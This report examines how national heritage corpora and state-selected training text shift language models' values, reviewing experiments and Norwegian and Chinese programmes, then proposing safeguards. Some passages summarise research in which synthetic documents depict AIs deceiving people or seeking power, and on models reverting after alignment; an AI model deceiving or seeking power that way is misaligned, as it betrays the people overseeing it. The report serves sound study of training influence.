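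A model can learn to write in the style of a period without adopting its outlook. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written gave the model's output almost the same spread of dates as genuine passages.

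Human experts were harder to fool. For a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 200 questions and answers about subjects that people understood differently a century ago. Experts then tried to pick the one genuine answer from four for each question. They chose correctly 56 per cent of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent. The fine-tuned model's answers were much more convincing than those of the two unmodified models, but experts could often still identify them by their content or attitudes.

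### What dilution does to the effect

Developers seldom train on such narrow data alone, so Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment with 200 ordinary assistant questions, about programming or everyday tasks, mixed in. The left-trained copy's average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and remained statistically significant on all ten subjects. The right-trained copy's shift fell from about 0.20 to 0.02 and remained significant on only two. The researchers suggest that the right-leaning answers lost more of their effect because they went against GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. If so, mixing in other data would weaken an archive's influence most where the archive disagrees with the foreign model being trained on it.

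Both versions of the experiment used the same 200 economics examples, and the model went through them equally often. The weaker effect therefore came from the other examples in the training data.

A rough extrapolation suggests that an archive's effect could be too small for any test of a practical size to detect. If the shift stayed proportional to the share, as it did for the left-trained copy, one-sided text making up 13.5 per cent of the mixture would move a model by 0.135 × 0.20 = 0.027. But newspapers are not one-sided. If 60 per cent of the articles that take a side favour a policy and 40 per cent oppose it, the net lean is 0.2, and the predicted shift falls to 0.027 × 0.2 = 0.005.

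Even this estimate may be too high, because the fine-tuning differed from next-word training on an archive in three ways. The fine-tuning examples had the same question-and-answer form as the test, so they acted directly on the assistant's replies, whereas newspaper articles don't have that form. The model had no further training that could have weakened the effect. And all 200 answers shared an outlook, so a single adjustment to the model improved its prediction of all of them, which would not happen with articles by thousands of journalists who disagree.

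The estimate could also be too low. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They post-trained three base models on mixtures in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the examples gave one group's answer. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favoured the more common answer by more than its share of the examples. Having the models reason before answering removed most of this exaggeration.

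On questions the training had not covered, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the examples. Nobody has tested whether next-word training behaves the same way. If it does, a newspaper archive that leans moderately towards keeping the wine monopoly could shift answers about the monopoly by more than the size of that lean would suggest, and answers about other subjects by less.

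### What one per cent of the pretraining text can do

Fine-tuning experiments don't show whether a small share of text can shape a model's disposition during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

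The researchers added artificial news reports, stories and research papers to one model's training text, in which an AI has a tempting chance to deceive people or gain power and declines it. For another model, they added documents in which the AI takes the chance. The additions made up about 1 per cent of the training text in both cases. The researchers trained a third model on text with most discussion of AI removed. They then gave each base model scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action.

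| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. This is the best evidence that a small share of pretraining text can change a model's disposition and that the change can survive post-training. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition, but a 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

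Changing a model with archive text would be much harder. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each scenario they covered, all making the same point about the exact role the model later played. Norwegian newspapers instead describe how Norwegians behave. They might influence an assistant similarly if it associated its role with Norwegians, for example because its instructions introduced it as a Norwegian assistant. Researchers could check this by running the same values test with and without that introduction.

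Post-training can reverse the effect of pretraining data. Training on the documents about badly behaved AIs made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training that model made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

Much larger changes to the training text can have less effect if the text does not push consistently in one direction. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each pretrained on a different mixture of English text, for social stereotypes. The mixtures produced broadly similar results. In one series, the share of a web collection called DCLM-Baseline rose in steps of a quarter while an older collection, Dolma, made up the rest:

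| Share of DCLM-Baseline | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the stereotyped sentence | 61.0% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 61.9% |

There is no steady trend, and chance may account for much of the variation. Among smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, the same score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Replacing all the text had less effect here than adding 1 per cent did in Tice and colleagues' experiment, presumably because both web collections contain much the same stereotypes. An archive whose writers agree may therefore have little influence if the other training text already favours the same views.

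### Whether post-training removes the effect

Post-training could remove any change an archive makes to a base model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models' opinions change during post-training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points in training, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

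Training on example answers changed the models' stances quickly. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and it was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, hardly became more neutral, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the training examples, since 72 per cent of those sampled from WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those from Alpaca were supportive. People use both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a library could likewise pass on opinions without intending to.

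The next step, training on preferences between answers, can evidently change a model's opinions if the preferred answers differ in opinion from the rejected ones, which they seldom do in ordinary preference data. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this training changes stances very little, but two of the three methods they tried raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27. When they built pairs of answers that clearly took opposite sides, one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raised support on immigration by 0.53.

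These findings suggest that the library's Norwegian instructions could influence Borealis's stated opinions more than the newspapers do. But the study deliberately left out the effect of pretraining. Measuring that effect requires base models pretrained on different text, like those of Tice and colleagues.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a design that needs less compute. It took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. The models were tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Something in the pretrained model therefore persists through fine-tuning, but it may not come from the training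 text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture.

Stereotypes seem to be similarly durable. In one model that Yahia and colleagues tracked throughout training, stereotypes formed within the first 7 per cent of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including in post-training. They were strongest where the stereotyped words often occurred together in the training text. For a warm-started national model, this would mean that most of its stereotypes formed long before training on the archive began.

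Political lean is harder to trace because, in the collections Ceron and colleagues examined, the post-training text leans the same way as the pretraining text on all eight policies. An assistant that shares its base model's lean may therefore have learned it from both.

The studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Bhatia and colleagues asked directly for opinions, and their instruction sets contained many examples of how to answer such questions. Ordinary instructions contain much less that would correct a framing effect or a stereotype. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training examples mainly covered misuse and toxic language, and hardly covered the deception and power-seeking they tested for. Post-training probably overrides the tendencies its examples address and leaves much of the rest in place.

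A model trained on a heritage corpus may therefore give an answer to "Should the state keep the wine monopoly?" that depends mostly on the instructions used in later training. The archive's influence would more likely survive in which people are portrayed as criminals in the model's short stories, or in the assumptions behind its advice about a family dinner.

A library that finds an unwanted lean can try to train it away, but the result depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues gave 11 copies of a Llama model different degrees of preference for Democratic or Republican answers. A second round of training on example answers, with opinions split roughly evenly, brought every copy back to equal agreement with both parties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on evenly split opinions changed their preferences little. Since these preferences came from fine-tuning, the experiment doesn't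 show how easily a library could remove a lean that a model acquired in pretraining.

A tendency that has disappeared from a model's answers may come back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models quickly return to their pretraining behaviour when researchers train them in the opposite direction to their post-training. This could complicate any comparison of Borealis 2 with Gemma 4. The library trained a finished assistant on ordinary text, which may have weakened Google's post-training and brought back tendencies from Google's pretraining. Those tendencies would look like an effect of the newspapers. The matched web-text arm proposed earlier would help researchers detect this, because web text should weaken Google's post-training too.

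### When order and repetition could raise the effect

A national library usually adds its archive late in training, which may give the text more influence than its share of the training data suggests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a final 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on descriptions of harmful requests with criticism of unsafe replies. All copies then had the same post-training.

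After training on example answers, these two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web copy but by only 24 in the safety copy. The last pretraining text had left a difference that the usual tests detected only after DPO. Researchers who compare national models should test them again after each step of post-training, even if an earlier test found no difference.

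The order of the texts had a large influence. When the researchers gave two copies the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, refusals on one test fell by 35 points in the copy that received the safety text last and by 51 points in the other. The safety text's advantage over web text also shrank as the dose became smaller relative to the earlier training. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled 1 per cent of that training, 3.0 points at 0.1 per cent and 0.5 points at about 0.01 per cent. The 3.0-point advantage varied so much between runs that it could be zero, although a smaller dose of about 0.1 per cent, given earlier in training, had a clear effect.

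Not all late text had this influence. A copy trained on text about norms and how AI models should behave kept no more of its refusals overall than the web copy did. That text is closer to an archive's opinion pages than the safety text is.

Tice and colleagues also found that text added late in training can have a strong effect. In one version, they added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, all within the last billion tokens of training. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had read about ten times as many such documents throughout training. Those 500 million tokens were 0.09 per cent of all the training text, almost the same as the newspapers' estimated share in Borealis 2. But they were half of the text in the final stage, compared with 13.5 per cent for the newspapers in Borealis 2's, and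 every document about AIs made the same point.

The library could measure the effect of order by training one model with the newspapers at the start of Aurora and another with them at the end. If the two models gave the same answers, the order would matter little, and the library could choose whichever gave better Norwegian.

Repetition could also raise an archive's influence, though repeating Nynorsk text ten times, as the library did, should have less effect than ten times as much new text. Text can also have an effect without being repeated. Lu and colleagues' safety text still protected refusals when it appeared only once in training, and 6,400 examples of scripted Chinese news were enough to change a model's answers about China.

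The newspaper tasks in the first Borealis models came later still, in post-training, where the effects of narrow data spread most easily to other subjects. The library could preview the tasks' effect by putting five examples in a model's prompt, which Graham and colleagues found often shows which way fine-tuning will push the model. If the preview showed no shift, fine-tuning could still cause one. Five right-leaning economics answers in the prompt hardly changed GPT-4.1's answers on most other subjects, although fine-tuning on the full set changed them a lot.

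### Dose, stage and observed shift

Of the experiments in the table, only Mímir used heritage text, and it did not test political values.

| Experiment | Added text and dose | Training stage | Observed shift | Heritage text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, economics | 200 one-sided answers, nothing else | Fine-tuning | About 0.20 left or right on a scale from 0 to 1 | No |
| The same, diluted | 200 one-sided answers and 200 neutral ones | Fine-tuning | 0.10 left or 0.02 right | No |
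| The same, think tanks | 92 left-leaning or 147 right-leaning answers | Fine-tuning | 0.11 left or 0.07 right | No |
| Betley and colleagues | Archaic bird names | Fine-tuning | Nineteenth-century persona | No, but old vocabulary |
| Underwood and colleagues | About 2,000 passages from 1905–1914 | Fine-tuning | Period style; in a smaller test, experts often still spotted the model | No, but old books |
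| Bhatia and colleagues | WildChat conversations | Post-training | Neutral answers on immigration up by 0.38 | No |
| Tice and colleagues | About 1% of all text | Throughout pretraining | Harmful choices 9% instead of 45%; after post-training, 9% instead of 34% | No |
| The same, late | 0.09% of all text, half of the last billion tokens | End of pretraining | Harmful choices 15.2% after post-training | No |
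| Lu and colleagues | 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of earlier training | End of pretraining | 9.1, 3.0 or 0.5 points less refusal lost in later training | No |
| Waight and colleagues | 6,400 examples of scripted news | Continued pretraining | More favourable answer about China almost 80% of the time | No, but newspapers |
| Mímir | 26 billion words of protected books and newspapers, about a third of the corpus | Pretraining, from scratch or warm-started | Better language skill; political values not tested | Yes |

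## Judging state selection of training text: concerns, replies and safeguards

Governments are already deciding which collections to pay for and who may choose from them, although nobody knows how much an archive changes a model. Critics worry that a state supplying training text will influence what citizens hear from chatbots. How serious that worry is depends mainly on the rule for choosing the text.

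### Three kinds of selection

| Kind of selection | What goes in | Who can keep out a published text because of its opinions | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete legal deposit | Everything published in the country | Nobody | Norway's digitised books, only some of which a public model can use so far |
| Licensed collection | Whatever rights holders allow | The rights holder | Norway's licensed newspapers |
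| Text chosen for its values | Whatever fits a list of approved values | The curator | China's CMV-LLM |

A deposit library has to accept a pamphlet against the monarchy as well as a history that praises it. The main worry about such a collection is who could get into print and whose work the library has scanned.

The law and the budget largely determine what goes into a licensed collection. Noor and Kanitroj (2025), in *Speaking in Code*, describe a similar case in Singapore. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch, largely so that it could use only text free of copyright. Nobody chooses such text for its politics, so any political lean is accidental and easy to overlook.

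A curator who chooses text for its values intends the corpus to favour those values. However, a programme's stated aims do not show which kind of selection it uses. Swedish officials want a model with Swedish values, but if authors and newspapers may contribute text whatever its outlook, the result is a licensed collection rather than one chosen for its values. A programme can also combine kinds of selection, for example by pretraining on licensed newspapers and then writing post-training examples to fit a list of national values. A reviewer should therefore classify each training stage separately.

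### What text chosen for its values did in China

A committee of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, released a training set of 100 million items that fit government policy, according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, 40 times the size of the approved set, so developers who want that much training text would have to add much more text from elsewhere.

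CMV-LLM, short for "China's mainstream values large language model", is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its developer, gotime, in *CMV-LLM*, describes curating large Chinese datasets and fine-tuning the model to match the country's mainstream values, but gives no figures. The model's online repository is called VC-LLM. This is also the name of a model by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Alignment*, which may be a version of the same project and has a much fuller description. They trained it in three stages:

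1. They took a Chinese adaptation of Llama 3 8B and continued its pretraining on 33.7 gigabytes of text. News made up 21 gigabytes, and most of the rest came from government websites, policy documents and meeting records.
2. They fine-tuned it on 940,168 questions and answers. These included 212,040 from the Xuexi Qiangguo app and 22,648 from foreign ministry spokespeople. Another model wrote most of the others from official documents.
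3. They had one model write provocative questions on sensitive subjects and a second answer them from the Chinese position. A third model discarded evasive or incomplete answers, which left 64,238 examples for a final round of fine-tuning.

The test had 174 questions in Chinese and in English, on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked each answer from 0 to 5. An answer fully in line with China's mainstream ideology earned 5 points and a neutral one earned 3, so a model that set out several points of view could not do well. The scores therefore measure agreement with official positions, which ordinary Chinese people may or may not hold.

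| Model | Chinese score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| A related Chinese Llama 3 assistant, without this training | 2.75 | 2.36 |
| VC-LLM after the official text and first fine-tuning | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| VC-LLM after the final fine-tuning | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the final fine-tuning only | 4.86 | 4.87 |

The final fine-tuning made by far the largest difference in English. Before that step, VC-LLM had already been trained on all the official text, yet its English answers scored slightly below those of the related assistant. Qwen was trained without the 33.7 gigabytes of official text and still scored higher than VC-LLM in both languages. Evidently, a developer does not need an official archive to make a model repeat official positions.

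The experiment does not show how much the official text contributed, because Gao and colleagues did not train a version without it. They also trained only a small set of additional weights at each stage, which may have limited what the model could learn from so much text. Models from the Qwen family both wrote the final answers and marked the test, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style. Any such bias probably explains only a little of the gain, since the judge gave exactly the same mark as human annotators on about 87 per cent of the answers.

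One of VC-LLM's weaker results shows the difference between values and knowledge. When asked about the 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union at Zhenbao Island, the model defended China's conduct but got the time and place wrong.

A second Chinese project, described in *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), built a corpus of 257,609 rules, short statements that each judge an action. An invented example is "It is good to give an older passenger your seat." The researchers sorted the rules under China's 12 official core socialist values. More than a quarter of the rules in the first version came from two English-language collections, which a Qwen model had filtered to remove rules that did not fit. Most of the rest came from Chinese sources such as the question-and-answer site Zhihu and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

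Forty reviewers then checked 36,000 of the rules. They deleted rules unrelated to the approved values and, where possible, rewrote those that conflicted with the values. Only 204 conflicted, presumably because the earlier filtering had removed most of them. Libraries don't rewrite texts to agree with the government, though they may fail to scan a dissenting pamphlet.

To see whether people shared these judgements, Wu and colleagues had five Chinese annotators and seven language models choose among a C-VARC answer, an answer based on the English-language rules, and a distractor. On politics, the annotators chose the C-VARC answer 86 per cent of the time and the models 57 per cent. The models ranged from 25 per cent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 86 per cent for two Chinese models. Five people cannot represent China, but the spread between the models suggests that a list of approved values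 matters most on politics.

The team also tested the corpus as a source of training data. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned rules into 5,000 realistic questions and answered them without access to the rules. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on a Chinese test of moral judgement from 81.5 to 86.1 per cent, while examples based only on the names of values raised it to 83.1. A Llama model's score rose from 62.9 to 66.0 per cent with the rule-based examples but fell to 53.1 with those based on names.

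In this experiment, DeepSeek supplied the judgements about situations taken from the corpus. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B directly on the rules, the effect was modest and varied between runs. Fine-tuning thus produced most of the demonstrated effect in both Chinese projects, so a reviewer could miss the most important selection by inspecting only a national library's books and newspapers.

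### Official views without their source

A chatbot's user sees only an answer, so they can't allow for the politics of its source as a newspaper reader can. Training "severs information and opinion from their source", according to the *Nature* study of Chinese state media quoted in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026). The study's researchers fear that states will now use training text to influence models on purpose.

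Supporters of national corpora can answthat excluding the archive would not keep state influence out of the training text. Web collections already contain state media and copies of official articles. They also contain advertising and paid product reviews, usually without a label that a model would learn from. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites research showing that even a basic source such as Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, reflects heavy censorship. Hendrix quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, which rates news sites, warning that foreign propaganda outlets increasingly imitate real media to get false claims into AI models.

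This is a good answer to anyone who treats the web as neutral. It doesn't solve the problem of missing sources, because a model trained on a well-catalogued archive also answers without naming the newspaper its information came from. Europeana's *The case for Public AI*, a white paper from European heritage professionals, presents traceability as a strength of heritage data. Readers can trace a text through the library's catalogue, but ordinary next-word training does not make the model's answers traceable.

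The catalogue still helps reviewers. If a Norwegian model starts describing a strike as lawless, researchers can search the archive for the papers that described it that way, then train a version without them. Nobody outside Google can do this with Gemma's training text. For ordinary users, letting the chatbot search the archive, as suggested earlier, would be a better remedy.

### Whose past becomes the nation's

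An archive may also turn the views of a past majority into "national values". Europeana warns in a white paper that training can turn gaps and biased descriptions in collections into machine-readable "facts". *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) argues more broadly that any training set is a selective reconstruction of the world and affects whose history a model treats as universal.

Norway's treatment of the Sámi is a test case. For about a century, the state pushed Sámi children to give up their languages and taught them in Norwegian at school. Officials and newspapers of the period wrote a great deal in defence of this policy, mostly in Norwegian. A model trained on that text could learn to describe the Sámi as a problem for the authorities to solve, even if most Norwegians today reject the policy.

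Libraries can reply that they also hold the opposition's work. Deposit laws cover minority newspapers and dissenting books, and a public library has more reason than a company to digitise texts in a language that few customers use. Norway's National Library, for instance, can now start to prepare its Sámi texts for training.

A library can hold a dissenting text without having scanned it, and leaflets are among the material Norway has scanned least. Adding Sámi-language text may also help Sámi speakers without changing what the model writes about them in Norwegian. Someone who asks about reindeer herding in Norwegian will probably get an answer that draws mainly on Norwegian text. To change that answer, the library may need Norwegian-language writing by Sámi authors, and a reviewer would have to test the model in both languages.

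Minorities don't always want models built for their languages. No government is funding a model fluent in Romani, and *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports fears that one could help police eavesdrop on Roma. Kayser-Bril also recalls that in the mid-1930s Moscow ordered every language in the Soviet Union to use Cyrillic because it saw other alphabets as seditious. He suggests that Spain may be supporting Catalan and Basque language technology partly to outdo regional governments that favour independence. Adding a neglected language therefore answers the concern only if its speakers have a say in whether and how it is done.

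VC-LLM's test is an extreme example of a majority deciding such matters. Its questions on ethnicity cover the Dalai Lama and the promotion of Mandarin, and the answer closest to the mainstream position gets the highest mark. A minority-language speaker who disagreed with that position would score badly on questions about their own language.

### What a later government could change

A later government can change a selection that is fair today. Suppose a corpus contains a million documents, of which 600 support oil drilling and 400 oppose it, and an official has 200 of the opposing documents removed.

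| | For | Against | Stance score | Size of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | +0.20 | 1,000,000 |
| After | 600 | 200 | +0.50 | 999,800 |

The corpus now leans much further towards drilling but is only 0.02 per cent smaller. A published list of sources with rounded word counts would look the same. The official could pick out the articles to remove with the classifiers that researchers use to measure a corpus's lean, without reading the million documents. Other training text would dilute the effect on a model.

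Defenders point to the independence of libraries. A minister who wanted to stop a library from collecting certain books would usually have to change the deposit law in public. But choosing which of its books go into a model is an internal decision, and a minister might influence it without changing the law. Norway's newspaper agreement offers some protection by leaving that choice to the National Library alone, but the library depends on the state for its budget.

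Funding decisions can change a corpus without any censorship. If Norway's book agreement gets no funding, a public model will continue to lack most recent books. The only reason for withholding funding may be to save money, but a government that disliked the country's authors could get the same result the same way.

An institution can also lose its independence quickly, as the reclassification of Voice of America in 2025 shows. A reviewer should recheck a library's independence before each new model is trained.

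Published inventories are a stronger safeguard if they list titles and dates for each version of the corpus, so that outsiders can see what has disappeared. Models that people have already downloaded also help, because a later government cannot change them and researchers can compare them with its new model.

### The case for public selection

Someone selects the training text for every model, and at present it is usually a company. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) argue in *European Public AI* that control of datasets, computing and finished products has become concentrated in a few private, non-European firms. Norwegian members of parliament can question the minister responsible for the National Library and change the library's budget, but they have no comparable power over the team at Google that chose Gemma's training text.

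Open Future's *AI, cultural heritage, and the public interest* (2026) defines public control as meaningful oversight with democratic accountability, and says this need not include owning every component. By this definition, Norway has public control over the text it adds but very little over the model it starts from. Europeana's white paper rejects both "pure market logic" and "centralised state control", so heritage bodies' support for public AI is not support for ministers choosing the texts.

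Public bodies also have a good record on licences. Noh cites an audit by the MIT Data Provenance Initiative of more than 1,800 training datasets, which found that over half of the licence labels were wrong and more than 70 per cent of the datasets lacked important information about attribution. Norway, by contrast, pays for its newspaper text under a published agreement. The limits of a lawful collection are easier to see, though it can still be lopsided.

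Supporters' most ambitious argument is that national text corrects an English-language default that nobody voted for. Noor and Kanitroj cite AI Singapore's figure that 95 per cent of models are trained mainly on English, alone or with Arabic, Chinese or Japanese. Less than 0.5 per cent of Llama 2's training text was in Southeast Asian languages. For SEA-LION the share was 13 per cent, although English still made up 64 per cent.

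The default does seem hard to shift. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers with people's on a moral foundations questionnaire and the World Values Survey. The models' answers resembled American ones, and the resemblance was only slightly weaker when the model came from China, was told to answer as a Chinese person, or was questioned in Chinese. Qwen's high scores on Gao and colleagues' test are consistent with this, because a model can follow the official line on Taiwan and still answer questions about family or fairness much as Americans do.

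This result strengthens the complaint about the default but weakens the case for the proposed remedy. Chinese companies have more text in their own language than Norway ever will, and their models still lean towards American answers. The paper suggests two possible causes but does not test them: the training text and distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output and may pass on its values. If distillation is the main cause, a library could add every newspaper it owns and the default could remain largely unchanged.

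A government may also want to set a default for people in other countries. In 2022, Spain allotted €1 billion over five years to a plan for its languages, and Kayser-Bril reports that one explicit aim is to dominate AI services in Latin America. The democratic argument is strongest when a public institution selects text for people who can hold it to account. It is weaker when the model is used abroad, because Mexicans, for example, did not elect the Spanish government.

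### Consent, control and who benefits

Heritage bodies worry at least as much about the terms on which they share their collections as about what models learn from them. Europeana's white paper draws on a consultation with more than 400 professionals, many of whom felt that openness now meant losing control. Libraries share their collections as a public service and don't expect payment for every use, but they complain that AI companies send bots to copy the material, leave the institutions with the server costs and give nothing back. Creative Commons' *The Prodigious Value of Sharing Heritage* also describes the strain that profit-driven AI companies put on institutions.

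By December 2026 this had become a political campaign. According to Open Future's *A different kind of AI, not just more of it* (2026), around 80 organisations, including the national libraries of Norway, Germany and the Netherlands, had endorsed a call to the European Commission. They want to be able to "negotiate, evaluate, contest and govern" AI systems, and to decide whether to enter a partnership at all. They also want EU support for AI development that uses public collections to depend on developers giving something back. The signatories include an institution that already trains a national model, so support for the call extends beyond libraries that companies have left out.

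Consent is harder to settle than payment. Norway's newspaper agreement gives no say to the people described in the articles, such as defendants in old court reports, or to readers who wrote to the editor decades ago. Noh makes a similar complaint on behalf of artists and cultural communities, who had no part in the decision to use their work and received no credit.

Europeana's white paper endorses the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which Indigenous organisations first drew up for data about their own peoples. Applied to Norway, the principles would give Sámi institutions authority over some material that the library owns or may legally use.

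Letting groups remove material about themselves conflicts with one attraction of legal deposit, that nobody can withdraw a text because they dislike it. If every group had this power, descriptions of abuse by the authorities might disappear along with insults. Refusing all removals, however, would repeat an old pattern in which others decide what to do with a minority's words. One compromise is to let a community withhold private or sacred material but require it to give public reasons for removing anything else. The library could also keep disputed articles in the archive for historians while leaving them out of the training text.

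A library may give a company a collection that improves its product without changing the model's values. The public would then have paid for the scanning without getting the national voice that ministers promised. A contract should therefore specify a return that someone can verify, such as better transcriptions for the library or free public use of the model.

### Checks that a reviewer can apply

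These concerns suggest five checks. The last column lists only what published sources confirm, so "none confirmed" does not mean a programme has failed.

| Check | What would satisfy it | Confirmed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and exclusion list | Titles, dates, word counts and repetitions for every version, with reasons for exclusions | Norway in part: the sources of Borealis 2's Aurora corpus and their word counts |
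| Selection at arm's length | Ministers may set languages and budgets but not choose titles or viewpoints | Norway in part: the newspaper agreement leaves the choice of licensed publications to the library |
| Minority review | Members of affected groups examine the text and the model, and publish their findings | None confirmed |
| Released paired models | Anyone can download models trained with and without the archive | Norway in part: the first Borealis models come in pairs, but differ only in about 10,000 newspaper tasks |
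| Repeated values tests | The same tests after every change to the text, starting model or post-training | None confirmed |

The inventory has to cover post-training, because in China the fine-tuning examples had more effect than gigabytes of official text. It should also record whether a text is missing because a publisher withdrew it, a court ordered its removal, the scan failed or an editor chose to leave it out. Listing the articles removed for defamation or privacy would draw attention to them, so the library could publish only how many were removed for each newspaper and year.

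To judge whether text is selected independently of government, a reviewer can ask who appoints and dismisses the people who choose it, and whether ministers must publish any instructions to them. The Content Board of the Dutch GPT-NL project gives people outside government some influence, but they have their own financial interests, and the board does not make the selection independent.

Minority review is easy to confuse with quality control. C-VARC had two reviewers for each rule it checked, and they agreed very closely. This shows that they applied the approved values consistently, but it cannot show that those values are fair to people who reject them. Sámi reviewers of a Norwegian model would need to be free to object to the selection rule itself, and they should see the model's Norwegian answers as well as its Sámi ones. Such a review is still needed even though Norway has included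 Sámi languages in the library's mandate, and that inclusion is a reason to hold it.

Releasing pairs of models lets outsiders run tests that the library did not think of or would prefer to avoid. The models are useful for this only if they follow the paired design described earlier. Talkie and its modern counterpart are not part of a national programme, but they show that developers can release models for this purpose.

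A national model needs a new values test at each release because its training text and starting model can change even when nobody intends to change its values. In Norway, the cutoff date for newspapers moves forward, rights holders withdraw articles, and the library has already moved from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Each test should compare the release with its own starting model and with the previous release. Some questions should stay the same so that results are comparable, and others should be new and kept secret until the test is over so that developers can't train the model to pass them.

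A reviewer who can obtain only one of these safeguards should ask for the paired models, because only comparing models can show whether an omission changed any answers. An inventory can reveal a suspicious omission, and an independent board can make one less likely.
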